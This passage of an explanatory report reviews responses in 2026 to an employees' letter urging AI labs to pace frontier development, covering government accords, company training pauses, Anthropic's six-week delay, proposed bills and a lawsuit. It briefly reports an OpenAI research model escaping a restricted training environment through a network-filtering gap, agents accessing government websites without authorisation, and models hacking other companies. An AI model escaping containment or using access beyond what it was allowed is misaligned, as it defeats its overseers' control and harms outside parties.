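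Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out "four layers of controls and auditing". Among other things, it asks for outside evaluators and independent oversight by each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Less than two weeks earlier, Karpf (2026) had asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The accord creates no tools for slowing development across companies or countries, and there is no evidence that it was a response to the letter. Basu describes it as Washington's response to a series of safety failures.

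During Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China. This is the closest match to what the employees' letter requested, and Amodei welcomed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A hotline could help the two governments build trust, but it cannot slow AI development, and no public evidence links it to the letter.

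### Why the companies slowed down

The companies did more than the government, although the signatories had not asked them to slow down. The table shows the main steps.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Reason given | Evidence of a link to the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI pauses model training | The Hugging Face breach | None |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Security incidents; a new model's hacking ability | None |
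| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | Faster AI progress; the breach | Amodei links to the letter and uses its name |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model's escape | None |
| 28 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in a more persistent model | None |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay of at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment | Only through Amodei's September essay |

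The August pause affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. A Chinese business report, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), links the pause directly to that summer's security incidents. OpenAI had also seen signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety rules. 刘 does not mention the letter, and adds that some outsiders doubted even the safety explanation, because a company could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly and nobody outside could tell the difference. But the new precautions were expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

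In September an internal research model found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says OpenAI's incident report links the second pause to this escape. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, instead mentions agents that accessed government websites without authorisation. The accounts differ on which incident mattered most, but both attribute the pause to the behaviour of OpenAI's own models.

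The letter may still have helped. OpenAI's chief scientist, its chief research officer and its head of safety, Saachi Jain, all signed it, and it was Jain who explained that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Knowing that hundreds of colleagues agreed may have made it easier for them to argue for a pause. But they had also seen what the models could do, which could explain both their signatures and their decisions.

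There is also reason to think the breach mattered more than anything the staff wrote. On 29 September, as Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking other companies. If so, private warnings failed to persuade the executives, and the company slowed down only after something had gone wrong in public. The letter was public, so it might have succeeded where private warnings had not, but we can't know whether it would have worked without the breach.

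### Amodei's essays and the six-week delay

Amodei's September essay has the best-documented link to the letter. He proposed a three-step plan "with the goal of *pacing the frontier*" and linked those words to the letter's website. His third step, coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, is close to what the signatories had asked for. But he wrote that he had been convinced by the sudden acceleration of AI progress since the summer and by the Hugging Face breach. Amodei had also signed the letter, so the letter and the essay are better read as two expressions of the same view than as cause and effect.

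Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is another possible influence on Amodei's essay. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the essay appeared only days after Coxon left. But the essay was 3,800 words long and contained a worked-out plan, so Amodei had probably started it before Coxon's departure.

In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes from the announcement. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

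The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will matter much less for safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of the six weeks. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Both judgements could be right, because a company can give up a valuable commercial lead without delaying dangerous AI by much.

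A less prominent part of the announcement may have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Lifland's group estimates that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei also wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, though these figures are very uncertain.

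A letter from employees could influence such decisions through the competition for staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Executives should learn something similar from a list of more than a thousand employees who want the option to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes Amodei's approach but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice to fit in at Anthropic. This route to influence is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the letter changed a decision in this way.

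### Congress and the Paris Call

The Next Web reports that Representative Ted Lieu tied the letter to a proposed AI kill-switch bill, and Sanders cited the companies' scientists when he demanded a pause in August. Both members of Congress used the letter to support a policy, but this doesn't show that the letter persuaded them to adopt it.

By early December, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none is law.

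- **FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill would not set binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

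There is no evidence that the letter prompted any of the three. The SAFE AI Act is closest to the letter in substance because it would let the government slow development, but only within the United States, whereas the signatories wanted an international effort. The Act's evaluators and limits on speed are more like Amodei's own proposals than the letter, which proposed no rules.

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that it sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The signatories of the July letter had addressed the US government, which did not sign the Paris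 Call. Neither did China, Google or Meta, although many people at Google and Meta had signed the letter. Again, there is no evidence of a link between the letter and the Call. The Call mainly concerns testing and warnings, which would be useful for pacing AI but not enough to achieve it.

### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

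Public warnings can therefore have effects that the people who issued them did not ask for or want. Altman and Amodei both signed the CAIS Statement, and neither did so to have a court shut down his company. American courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, and it is awkward for a company to dismiss a danger as fantasy after its chief executive has publicly warned about it. An ordinary employee's signature is less useful to the plaintiffs, since the comments on *Pacing the Frontier* carry a notice that they are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views.

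Even with the warnings, the plaintiffs have to persuade the court that developing the models is an unfair business practice and that stopping it is a suitable remedy. The court has not decided either question. The subscribers who brought the antitrust suit in September object to a coordinated slowdown, so the companies face pressure from both sides.

Company lawyers may now advise executives not to sign such letters, which would make future letters less informative. But there would still be other evidence, because companies that sell shares to the public have a legal duty to disclose serious risks. Anthropic, for example, warned investors in the leaked prospectus for its stock market listing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".
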